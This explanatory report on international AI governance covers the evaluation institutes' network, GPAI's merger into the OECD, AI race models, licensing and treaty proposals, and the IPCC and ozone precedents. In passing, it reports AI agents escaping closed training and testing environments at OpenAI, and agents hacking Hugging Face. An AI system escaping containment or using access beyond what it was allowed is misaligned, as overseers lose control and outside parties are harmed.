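Members work by consensus. They publish what they agree on and list the rest as open questions, and their reports describe no voting procedure. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, sets out eight points of agreement. Evaluators should:

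- decide what they want to learn before they design a test
- explain their methods so that others can repeat the work
- choose between measuring a model at its best and measuring it in ordinary use, and set it up accordingly
- check the results for errors, for instance by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state how uncertain the results are and make tests resemble real use
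- consider how the model performs in different languages and cultures

Two institutes can test the same model and get very different results if they don't follow the same testing rules. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 20 per cent. One that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report about 89 per cent. A minister comparing the two figures might conclude that the model had become far more dangerous.

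The network left five questions open. Members had not settled what evaluators should do first with limited money, how much they should publish, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it. They also disagreed about whether evaluations should use risk models, by which they meant an account of how the ability being tested could lead to harm, which is looser than a calculation of likelihood and damage. By July 2026, Singapore had written about testing whole systems, Canada about publication, and France about priorities. None of the three had written about risk models, so a government that wants an international body mainly for risk modelling will not find that work in the network yet.

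In the same month the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), named after the network's initials and written for outside evaluators who test models for governments and businesses. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guidance's subjects, which include choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and measuring how well a model can perform when testers try hard to draw out its abilities. The members planned to work next on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

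The guidance appeared about 20 months after the network's launch. The UN's scientific panel released its preliminary report in the same month, about 22 months after governments agreed to create the panel and 11 months after the General Assembly created it. The comparison is a little unfair to the institutes, which had also tested models together, including in several languages, but it gives little support to the idea that a network of existing bodies will always publish sooner than a new organisation.

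In November 2026 nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They recognised that the network could help make evaluations more comparable and more accessible to other regions, but gave it no money or formal task. Only four of the signatories, Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, were members of the network.

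### What happened to the Global Partnership on AI

Governments had already tried a light, non-regulatory AI partnership. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began as a Canadian proposal for an International Panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC. France took up the idea, and every G7 member except the United States supported it. The United States joined in 2020, partly to influence the project and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The founders replaced "panel" with "partnership" because the first Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. GPAI started in 2020 with 15 members.

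The Global Partnership on AI's experts formed working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Centres in Montreal and Paris organised their work, and a third later opened in Tokyo. The Canadian, French and Japanese governments each paid for the centre in their own country, and a secretariat at the OECD handled administration.

Andrew Wyckoff's *A new institution for governing AI?* (Brookings, 2024) explains why the partnership achieved so little. Canada and France ran the substantive work through their centres, and other members felt that the partnership was not really theirs. Those members also couldn't easily pay for the work, because it is nearly impossible for one government to fund another's research centre. The founders had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. With no reliable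 income, the partnership kept losing staff.

By 2024 a member's annual contribution towards the secretariat was €54,000. If all 29 members had paid that much, the total would have been about €1.6 million a year. Wyckoff thinks a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, which is near the bottom of Curl's range for an assessment body. GPAI's centres also received national funding, but members could not direct that money together.

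The participants also disagreed about what GPAI was for. Many experts thought they would recommend policies, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments should make policy and GPAI should produce practical tools for carrying it out. The experts grew frustrated, and Wyckoff describes "a dearth of useful outputs". Over the same period, the OECD's own expert group helped produce a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a project to track AI incidents. Experts who wanted practical results moved towards the OECD.

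GPAI did succeed in recruiting countries. Its membership nearly doubled in four years and came to include Argentina, Brazil and Senegal.

The OECD's agreement to host GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Members failed to negotiate a new agreement, so they extended the existing one by six months while a working group looked for a solution. GPAI (2024) told members in a concept note that the options were a separate secretariat outside the OECD or a merger with the OECD's AI work. Members chose the merger, which the OECD announced in July 2024.

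The merged partnership kept GPAI's name and began with 44 countries as equal members. It makes decisions by consensus, and new members must accept the OECD's AI principles. Most of its money comes from the OECD's core budget. The concept note proposed an annual fee of €20,000 for members that do not contribute to that budget. The three centres kept seats on the steering group, but the full membership must approve anything they publish under the GPAI name.

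Wyckoff favoured the merger and later co-wrote the Brookings paper on networks, so he is not a neutral judge. He concludes that the UN should use an existing body with a good record instead of creating a new one. GPAI's history supports part of that advice, because an established organisation had the staff and money that the new partnership lacked. But GPAI also failed because it was too much like a network, with national centres that could not share funds, a borrowed secretariat and voluntary contributions. Its members fixed this by moving it into an organisation with permanent staff and assessed contributions. Founders of a new AI body could secure both from the start, though they would have to persuade governments to pay.

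### How many countries to include

A network can begin with countries that already agree, but it then leaves out most of the world. The institutes' network has only one member from Africa, Kenya, and none from Latin America. China, a leading AI developer, is also outside it.

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) compares several possible groups of countries for writing AI safety standards. She rates each group on how quickly it can write and revise standards (responsiveness), how widely those standards are supported (legitimacy), and how much technical knowledge the people involved have (expertise).

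| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Work that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly US allies | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and shared tests |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A global standards committee | Low | High | Low | Common vocabulary and technical compatibility |

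The institutes' network has nearly the same members as the first group, but it adds Kenya and has no separate seats for Germany and Italy. The ratings are Fort's judgements, made before the network had met. She rates the global committee low on expertise because most of its members are general standards organisations, but that would change if safety institutes advised their national delegations. She thinks the groups could work in parallel, with a small group drafting a standard and submitting it to the global committee.

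Kerry and colleagues reply similarly to the charge of exclusion. They would start with the countries where companies build advanced AI and then bring in others, as the Hiroshima Process did. They think a small group can be enough for testing models, but not for computing, skills and data in poorer countries, where they say the UN has "a vital organizing function". They are therefore less opposed to a UN role than the general argument for networks might suggest.

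This reply works best for things that non-members can copy. A ministry in Peru can download and use the network's guidance without being a member, but it had no vote on what the guidance contains and cannot ask the members to test a model in Quechua before they move on to testing agents.

### National politics and shared money

A network of national bodies also depends on the governments that control them. Digital Watch noted in late 2024 that the American institute relied on a presidential order and could change with the next administration. By June 2025 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary had told it to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards. NIST, the centre's parent agency, announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that US aims for the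 network include promoting innovation, reflecting "American values" and countering "authoritarian influence", and that the centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions. The United States stayed in the network and contributed technical work, but on terms that would make it hard to admit China.

Supporters of networks can answer that the other members could carry on if one left, and that treaty organisations have political troubles too, as the UN did when the United States withheld its dues. The first point holds for meetings and guidance but is less convincing for access to models, since many of the leading developers are American and the remaining institutes would depend on what those companies, and perhaps their government, allowed. The British institute is also under pressure at home. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as being in a delicate position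 as calls for regulation grow.

Funding is a harder problem for a network. An informal group is not a legal entity, so it cannot hold a common fund, hire staff or sign a contract for computing power. To pay for a testing tool together, its members would need someone else to collect the pledges.

Existing organisations can fill the gap. The OECD accepts dues from its members and voluntary contributions for particular projects. Governments and companies can also combine contributions for a single purpose. In 2024 the United States announced $100 million to widen access to AI around the world, of which $30 million was American foreign aid and the rest was funding or credits from leading AI companies. This approach avoids the delay of creating a fund, but the donors decide what to offer, and credits for a company's own services also help it find customers.

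By 2026 Brookings itself was describing AI governance as "increasingly fragmented", in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*. That September, leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reached agreed levels of capability. The signatories included leaders from Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore, which make up half of the institutes' network. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain, France and Japan were not on the list when it was published, although it remained open.

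Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both that call and, seven weeks later, the Paris Declaration. They evidently saw no contradiction between using the existing network for evaluations and considering a new institution for verification, which the network does not do.

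## The case that a body without enforcement cannot do the job

People who want an AI agency with inspectors and penalties argue that research and advice don't address the main problem. In their view, developers already know that advanced AI is dangerous but race to build it anyway, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. A research body can show that company how to be careful, but it cannot make the company's rivals slow down too.

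Some AI developers say that competition makes it hard for a company to be cautious alone. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They argued that without shared rules cautious companies would fall behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). That September, after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment at OpenAI, the company had paused training and evaluation of its strongest models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". The head of Anthropic also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). These statements are imperfect evidence, since a company may also want rules that slow its competitors.

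Some campaigners for binding limits therefore regard a CERN for AI as a distraction. They argue that unless the companies paused, a new public laboratory would stay two or three generations behind them, and its discoveries would not change the companies' incentives. They want governments to agree first on red lines that no developer may cross, and then to create an agency like the IAEA to check compliance. Their case assumes that AI safety lacks political will and enforcement more than it lacks research. Someone who thinks that nobody yet knows how to make very advanced AI safe could reasonably want both the laboratory and the agency.

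### When a precaution pays

A simple inequality makes the argument exact. A developer takes a precaution if:

harm avoided > cost of the precaution + competitive advantage lost

Harm here means only harm to the developer, such as lawsuits, lost customers or a ban. The advantage lost is whatever the developer gives up to rivals by releasing its model later or making it less capable.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to hold back a new model for a month of security tests. The numbers below are invented and could stand for tens of millions of dollars.

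| Situation | Harm avoided | Cost | Advantage lost | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside help | 6 | 4 | 5 | No: 6 is less than 9 |
| A shared testing tool and a better risk model | 7 | 1 | 5 | Yes: 7 is more than 6 |
| The same help, but a more valuable lead | 7 | 1 | 12 | No: 7 is less than 13 |
| No outside help, but every rival must test too | 6 | 4 | 0 | Yes: 6 is more than 4 |

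In the second row, a non-regulatory body has done its job. Its tool cuts the cost from 4 to 1, and the company learns from the body's risk model that it had underestimated the harm. The company needed both, because the tool alone would have left the two sides equal at 6.

In the third row, being first is worth so much that no tool is enough, since even a free one would leave 7 against 12. A new risk estimate could change the result, but only if the evidence supported a figure above 13, and an honest modeller cannot promise that. Pooled funding pays for the tool but does not change the value of being first.

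A binding rule changes the last term. If every rival must run the same tests, a company loses little by running them, and the company in the fourth row runs them even at the original cost and with the original estimate. A penalty can have the same effect when the rule doesn't cover some rivals. The company in the third row is 6 short, so its expected penalty would have to exceed 6. The fine this requires depends heavily on detection. It has to exceed 12 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 60 if they catch a tenth.

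The inequality also leaves out harm to anyone other than the developer. If a faulty model would cost its developer 7 and the public 500, the developer leaves the 500 out of its decision unless courts, insurers or customers make it pay. National liability law could do that without an international body.

### What the race models add

In the inequality, the advantage lost is a fixed number, but in published models of AI races it depends on how much the winner gains and what the rivals do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces this idea to work on patent races and to a 2016 paper by Armstrong and others, which showed how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

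*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers the bleakest version of this argument. In its model, a catastrophe would hit every company, whichever one caused it, and the winner takes nearly all the profit. Each company would suffer the same damage from a catastrophe whether it had hurried or not, so the size of that damage doesn't affect its decision. Companies deploy as fast as they can even when they expect to lose by it, in what the paper calls the "suicide region", and doubling the estimated damage would not slow them down. If this model is right, a body that produces better estimates of how bad a disaster would be will not change what the leading developers do.

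In other models, research can do more to help. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let each of two firms choose its speed at every moment, from a full pause to a full sprint. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can pace themselves more easily when safety knowledge advances faster or the risk of disaster is higher. Both results favour a research body, which could speed up safety work and correct firms that underestimate the risk. But in one version of the model, racing remains a stable outcome even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the technology possibly can, because each firm still races if it expects the other to.

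*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) shows how much the choice between racing and a moratorium depends on the prize. In its model, two countries each make that choice. A country that races while the other pauses improves its odds of winning according to a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ, where s is the level of safety it keeps, from 0 to 1, and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. The winner gets 1, and a loser that comes through safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage.

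If two countries are evenly matched, s has the paper's value of 0.85 and σ is 0.15, then B equals 1, and racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 73 per cent. Assuming for simplicity that a catastrophe is worth zero, racing is worthwhile in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) as long as it carries less than about a 32 per cent chance of catastrophe. If winning is only slightly better than losing (W = 0.2), that threshold falls to about 5 per cent. A credible estimate of a 10 per cent risk would therefore stop a country from racing in the second case but not in the first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that governments may behave as in the first case, with officials tolerating a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind a rival seems worse.

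*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people raced to develop a technology and could do so safely or unsafely. Players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Companies have boards and lawyers, which the players did not, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in the industry. But it suggests that correcting people's view of the risk would not be enough to prevent unsafe development, and that the companies in second and third place need the most attention.

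### When caution brings a reward

Amodei thinks competition can also encourage responsible practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the inequality, a good reputation reduces the advantage lost. The company in the first row of the table would start testing once the advantage lost fell from 5 to below 2. A body without powers could help by publishing which companies take which precautions.

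Yet Amodei no longer relies on reputation alone, and now wants laws that require testing and limit how fast companies use new models to build better ones. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If both are right, a company acting alone can lose a good part of its lead while barely delaying dangerous capabilities.

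### Agencies with powers

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief by the campaign group ControlAI, describes what enforcement would involve. It proposes turning national AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three licences. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and data centres would need another if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. A data centre running at that speed would take about three years to train a model at the first threshold, so the rule would cover many that are too slow to build a frontier model on their own. The third licence would cover people who build applications on a licensed model. The regulator could withdraw licences, delete systems and pursue criminal charges, and its board could order a shutdown.

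These are national powers, and a company that obeys them can still lose to one abroad. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty to close that gap. They call it conditional because development above a threshold could continue unless auditors found the risk unacceptable. It would work in this order:

1. AI safety institutes set a threshold for training computation and revise it over time.
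2. Cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computing they use, which reveals who is training large models.
3. Public testers with access to a model's inner workings evaluate it during development, while accredited private auditors check the developer's security and management.
4. If the institutes conclude that the risk is unacceptable, the developer's government must make it pause.

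Inspectors would verify all this with customs and financial records, satellite images and site visits. The treaty would ideally cover military models, and Scholefield and colleagues say it would need to include both the United States and China to be effective. It would exempt nobody, not even a CERN for AI, whereas several earlier proposals allowed an international laboratory to build models that were off limits to everyone else.

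Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further and want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict large training runs and dangerous research until developers can proceed safely. They make verification central because the two countries do not trust each other.

Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties have been more effective when they deal with trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. The comparison probably overstates the effect of enforcement, because states may agree to penalties mainly where they already intend to comply.

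A different plan is meant to enforce rules without relying on governments. Bayer, in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, notes that companies increasingly provide powerful models through APIs and can already cut off customers who break their terms. The European Union would launch her organisation, which would keep a registry of licensed APIs for high-risk models. A company that broke the organisation's principles could lose its place in the registry, have its access keys revoked or appear on a public list of offenders. Registered APIs might also share an internet domain, .aiapi, to help users recognise them. The organisation would deal only with catastrophic risks and leave out privacy and bias, on which governments disagree.

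Losing API customers would be a real penalty for a company that sells access to its models, but Bayer lists ways around it, including unregistered or cloned APIs, models that a company uses only internally, and capture of the organisation by the companies it oversees. Internal use is a large gap. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from testing environments, and a licence for selling access would not have stopped them. Someone would also have to make unregistered services unattractive, because a developer removed from the registry would lose little if customers and hosting companies continued to use its services.

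### What OpenAI proposed in May 2026

On 13 May 2026, shortly before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a US-led global AI governance body that included China. He compared it to the IAEA. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he emphasised the IAEA's safety standards and suggested building the new body by linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with AI safety institutes elsewhere.

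Lehane did not propose any power to inspect, license or punish developers. Most of the institutes he wanted to link have no such powers at home, and linking them would not create any. OpenAI's plan for the United States, published three weeks later, had a similar limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the government evaluator in that plan could not block a model's deployment. Despite the comparison with the IAEA, the body Lehane described would have been closer to the existing network of institutes, with American leadership and a Chinese seat.

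Altman added an incentive in July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), his forum would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Withholding the technology could put pressure on a country that relies on American models, but it would do little to restrain the companies that make those models, or China, which builds its own. Altman still hoped the forum would guard against "unsafe racing" by the companies.

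OpenAI does want binding rules, but from national governments. In September it wrote that using AI to speed up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and called for mandatory American regulation. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents national law as the foundation for an international framework. In November Altman and Brockman proposed limits for all leading developers, but Constantin notes that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

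### Three replies

Critics of an enforcing agency reply that it would have to measure things nobody can yet measure. Scholefield and colleagues largely concede this. They quote the British institute's own view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, and they describe how small changes in a test's wording can alter a model's score. If a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, that is fairly good evidence that it is safe in that respect. But a pass may be little evidence that it is dangerous, because a model that answers biology questions well cannot necessarily help a novice build a weapon. A regulator that stopped a billion-dollar project on such evidence would probably be challenged in court.

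Computing thresholds are easier to check, but they go out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues set the starting point from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Using chips' own hardware to track them would help inspectors, but it needs more research.

Supporters of enforcement can answer that some rules do not depend on these measurements. An auditor can check whether a company guards its model weights or has an emergency plan, as inspectors already do in other dangerous industries. This answer works less well for the question people most want settled, whether a particular model is too dangerous to build. Lifland accepts that decisions to block a model will involve contested judgement calls, but he still prefers that a government make them rather than a company judging its own product.

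The second reply is that the great powers may refuse inspections. White House officials had indicated before Lehane's briefing that they would reject worldwide AI governance, and *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the two leading AI powers as moving further apart. A treaty without either of them would leave its members' companies exposed to the competition it was supposed to remove.

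National laws could still remove the advantage that one American company gains over another by skipping a precaution. How much that helps depends on how long a slowdown would have to last. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He thinks the United States should pause first, partly to convince China that it is serious. Governments may also change their minds about racing if they come to see it as against their own interests, as in the two-country model, and a shared assessment of the risk could help persuade them.

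The remaining reply is that an advisory body can come first and gain powers later. The IAEA offers some support for this, since states approved its statute in 1956, over a decade before the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it much of its present role. This history also weakens the campaigners' claim that red lines come before the agency. Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend reporting AI incidents and improving evaluations before a treaty, because the public may support strict rules only after seeing concrete harm.

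But starting without enforcement powers and adding them later takes time, and people who expect a catastrophe within a few years do not think the world can wait a decade. The body may also be hard to turn into a regulator. A company that willingly lets researchers test its models may stop once their findings could lead to a fine. Founders could provide for later powers in the original agreement, but that would put off governments that oppose regulation.

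### Evidence that would decide between them

The two sides disagree most about how much of their advantage companies lose by pausing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed work on their most advanced models, which offers a way to estimate this loss. If they lose few customers or staff and rivals do not overtake them, the loss is small enough for tools and risk models to matter. If they lose a lot and other companies conclude that they should never pause, the case for enforcement becomes much stronger.

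When someone publishes a good safety test that costs almost nothing to run, researchers can also check the race argument by recording which developers adopt the test and whether they delay a release after a bad result. Widespread adoption, including by companies that are behind, would count against the argument. If only the leaders used the test, or if every developer ran it and released its models despite bad results, cost would not have been the main obstacle.

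Researchers could also compare voluntary and compulsory precautions at the same companies. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Illinois has passed a law requiring independent checks of some safety disclosures. If companies do equally careful work under both, the legal power adds little. The comparison would be fairest for precautions that slow a product down, since companies have little reason to resist easy ones.

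Supporters of enforcement also need to show that inspectors can catch violations. Governments could test this by hiding a large training run, or planting a dangerous ability in a test model, and measuring how often inspectors found it. At a detection rate of one in ten, the company in the table would need to face a fine of more than 60 before it took a precaution that cost 1, and the money would be better spent for now on improving the tests. A high detection rate would remove the best technical reason for waiting, but Washington and Beijing would still have to be persuaded to let the inspectors in.

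## Do governments act on scientific assessments that bind no one?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research for governments since 1988, but it cannot make them cut emissions. Several proposals for an AI panel use it as their model. Its record suggests what an AI panel could achieve without inspectors or penalties, and what governments can do to a panel whose findings they dislike.

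### How the climate panel produces a report

The IPCC's members are governments. In each cycle it publishes three main reports, on the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to cut emissions, followed by a synthesis. Each main report goes through five steps:

1. Governments commission the report. Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and governments approve it.
2. Governments and other organisations nominate authors, and the scientific bureau in charge of the report selects them.
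3. The authors write a draft, and outside experts comment on it.
4. The authors revise the draft, and experts and governments comment on the new version. Governments then comment on a short summary for policymakers.
5. Government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line.

Outside experts normally had eight weeks for their review under the rules reprinted in the National Academies' *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication*. Delegates "accept" the long chapters behind the summary without negotiating them. The IPCC (2018) defines accepting a text as agreeing that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced. But most people read only the summary, as Aberystwyth University's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* (2024) points out.

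The 2013 physical science report had 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 contributing authors, according to Hicks and Ward. Each assessment takes longer than the last. The dates below come from Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the standoff over the next reports.

| Cycle | Began | Final report | Length | Time taken to agree a timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 1988 | August 1990 | 1 year 9 months | 7 months |
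| Second | February 1992 | December 1995 | 3 years 10 months | 1 year 4 months |
| Third | September 1997 | September 2001 | 4 years | 1 year 1 month |
| Fourth | April 2002 | November 2007 | 5 years 7 months | 1 year 8 months |
| Fifth | April 2008 | November 2014 | 6 years 7 months | 1 year 5 months |
| Sixth | October 2015 | March 2023 | 7 years 5 months | 1 year 11 months |
| Seventh | July 2023 | 2029 (planned) | about 6 years | no agreement after 3 years 5 months |

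The pandemic and an unusually large number of extra reports account for some of the sixth cycle's length. The seventh cycle has stalled for a different reason.

### What governments do with their control

Governments can use the approval meeting to remove findings. In 2014, delegates could not agree on how to describe differences in emissions between countries, and with time running out they dropped the material from the summary, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*. Governments also try to limit a report's contents much earlier, when they approve its outline, according to the scholarly chapter *Politics of approval*.

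*The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) argues that governments tolerate criticism of their plans much better than criticism of what they have already done, which makes past policies harder for the IPCC to assess. An AI panel that needed governments' approval might likewise find it harder to report that a member's AI law had failed than to describe future dangers.

Governments currently disagree about when the IPCC should finish its three main reports. In 2028 they will complete the second global stocktake, a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement on climate change, and dozens of countries want all three reports finished by then. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want more time, arguing that scientists and officials in poorer countries cannot write and review so much so quickly. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the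 University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the objections about inclusion are legitimate.

Governments failed at six successive meetings to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's reports. At the sixth, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, they narrowed seven possible timetables to four. Two would deliver all the reports by October 2028, and the others would leave one or two reports until 2029 (Bomzan 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

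The dispute then spread to the budget. The IPCC's secretariat cannot spend the money it already holds unless governments approve a budget, and some governments opposed spending plans that seemed to favour one timetable. Governments agreed a partial budget for 2027 at an online meeting in December, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). More than 30 African countries had warned that poor connections and unreliable electricity would make it hard for them to take part, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten managed to. Governments again postponed the decision on the timetable, this time to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027.

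Governments can stall a body that has no power over them if it needs their consent to proceed. Drafting has continued, but the authors do not know when their work is due.

### Whether the reports changed policy

People involved in climate negotiations think the IPCC's reports matter. Observers credit the fifth-cycle reports with informing the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors attended workshops during the first stocktake and pushed back when countries made weak arguments. He said this helped establish that national pledges fell far short of the 1.5°C goal and that cutting emissions was fairly cheap.

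These judgements come from people who work in the process, and they concern the wording of agreements. Emissions are a harsher standard, and the world now emits over 50 per cent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990, when the first report came out. That does not prove the reports failed, because emissions might have risen further without them.

The effect of an assessment on policy is hard to measure because every government receives the same report on the same day, which leaves no comparison group. Researchers can count how often negotiators cite the IPCC, but a government may cite a finding to justify something it had already decided. They can compare policies before and after a report, but an election or a fall in the price of solar panels may explain the change. A more convincing study would check whether governments that had opposed a specific proposal, such as a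 temperature limit, changed their position after the assessment and gave its findings as their reason.

If the delays cause the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to miss the 2028 stocktake, researchers may be able to test the reports' influence by comparing that stocktake's conclusions with those of the first, which had a complete set of reports. The test would be rough because governments would have other science to use. De Pryck notes that they also submitted work by the UN Environment Programme, the International Energy Agency and Oxfam to the first stocktake. Matti Goldberg, a former UN climate secretariat staff member, expects timely reports to put more pressure on governments but not to change the "fundamental calculations of interest" behind their positions.

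The long fight over the timetable is also indirect evidence of influence. Governments would have little reason to delay documents nobody used, or spend days arguing over single lines in them.

### Why the ozone assessments did better

Scientific assessments had a clearer effect on the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying ozone. They also agreed to review the treaty's limits at least every four years from 1990, using reports from expert panels. In 1990 they decided to end CFC production in richer countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls.

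Governments wrote the ozone reports into the treaty's timetable, but they do not approve the reports line by line. One panel assesses the state of the ozone layer, and another, which includes experts from industry, assesses which uses of ozone-depleting chemicals have workable substitutes. When the evidence justifies faster cuts in a substance the treaty already covers, governments can change the dates without ratifying a new agreement.

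*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the treaty's success to clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and financial and technical help that made joining attractive to developing countries. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Governments used the non-binding assessments to tighten binding rules, so the case is not evidence that advice alone is enough.

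The industries were different too. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. In March 1988, days after an international group of scientists reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It could expect to sell the substitutes. But almost every business and household uses fossil fuels, and for most of the IPCC's history the alternatives cost more.

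Frontier AI resembles the ozone case in having few producers. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that only a handful of organisations have trained frontier models. It put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. An assessment could therefore have a large effect even if it persuaded only a few companies and two governments.

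On substitutes and cost, AI is closer to climate change than to ozone depletion, and may be worse than climate change. The panel also found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, so developers have no safer product to switch to, whereas DuPont did. A company that waits for a safer product falls behind its rivals. The science is also less settled. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which studies the IPCC as a model for AI researchers, observes that experts disagree most about the extreme risks.

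A treaty like the Montreal Protocol would be easier to reach if someone first invented a cheap way to make advanced AI controllable. A research body might help invent one, but an assessment panel can only report whether anyone has.

### The UN's AI panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution created the UN's AI panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI and hear the panel's findings.

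The panel's forty members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The UN secretary-general recommended a list, and the UN General Assembly appointed the members to three-year terms starting in February 2026. They serve as individuals. The Assembly allows no more than two members from any one country or employer and bars UN staff. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The current co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

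Company employees can join the UN's AI panel if they disclose their conflicts of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, and expresses doubt that the panel can be fully independent of the industry. Four of the forty members cannot control a report, and they may know things that academics do not. But because the panel works by broad consensus, any determined group has a chance to soften the wording about its own employers.

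The panel does not need any government's approval for what it writes. The resolution provides only for the co-chairs to update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. The panel says that it had "full discretion" over its preliminary report and that its members do not necessarily endorse every point.

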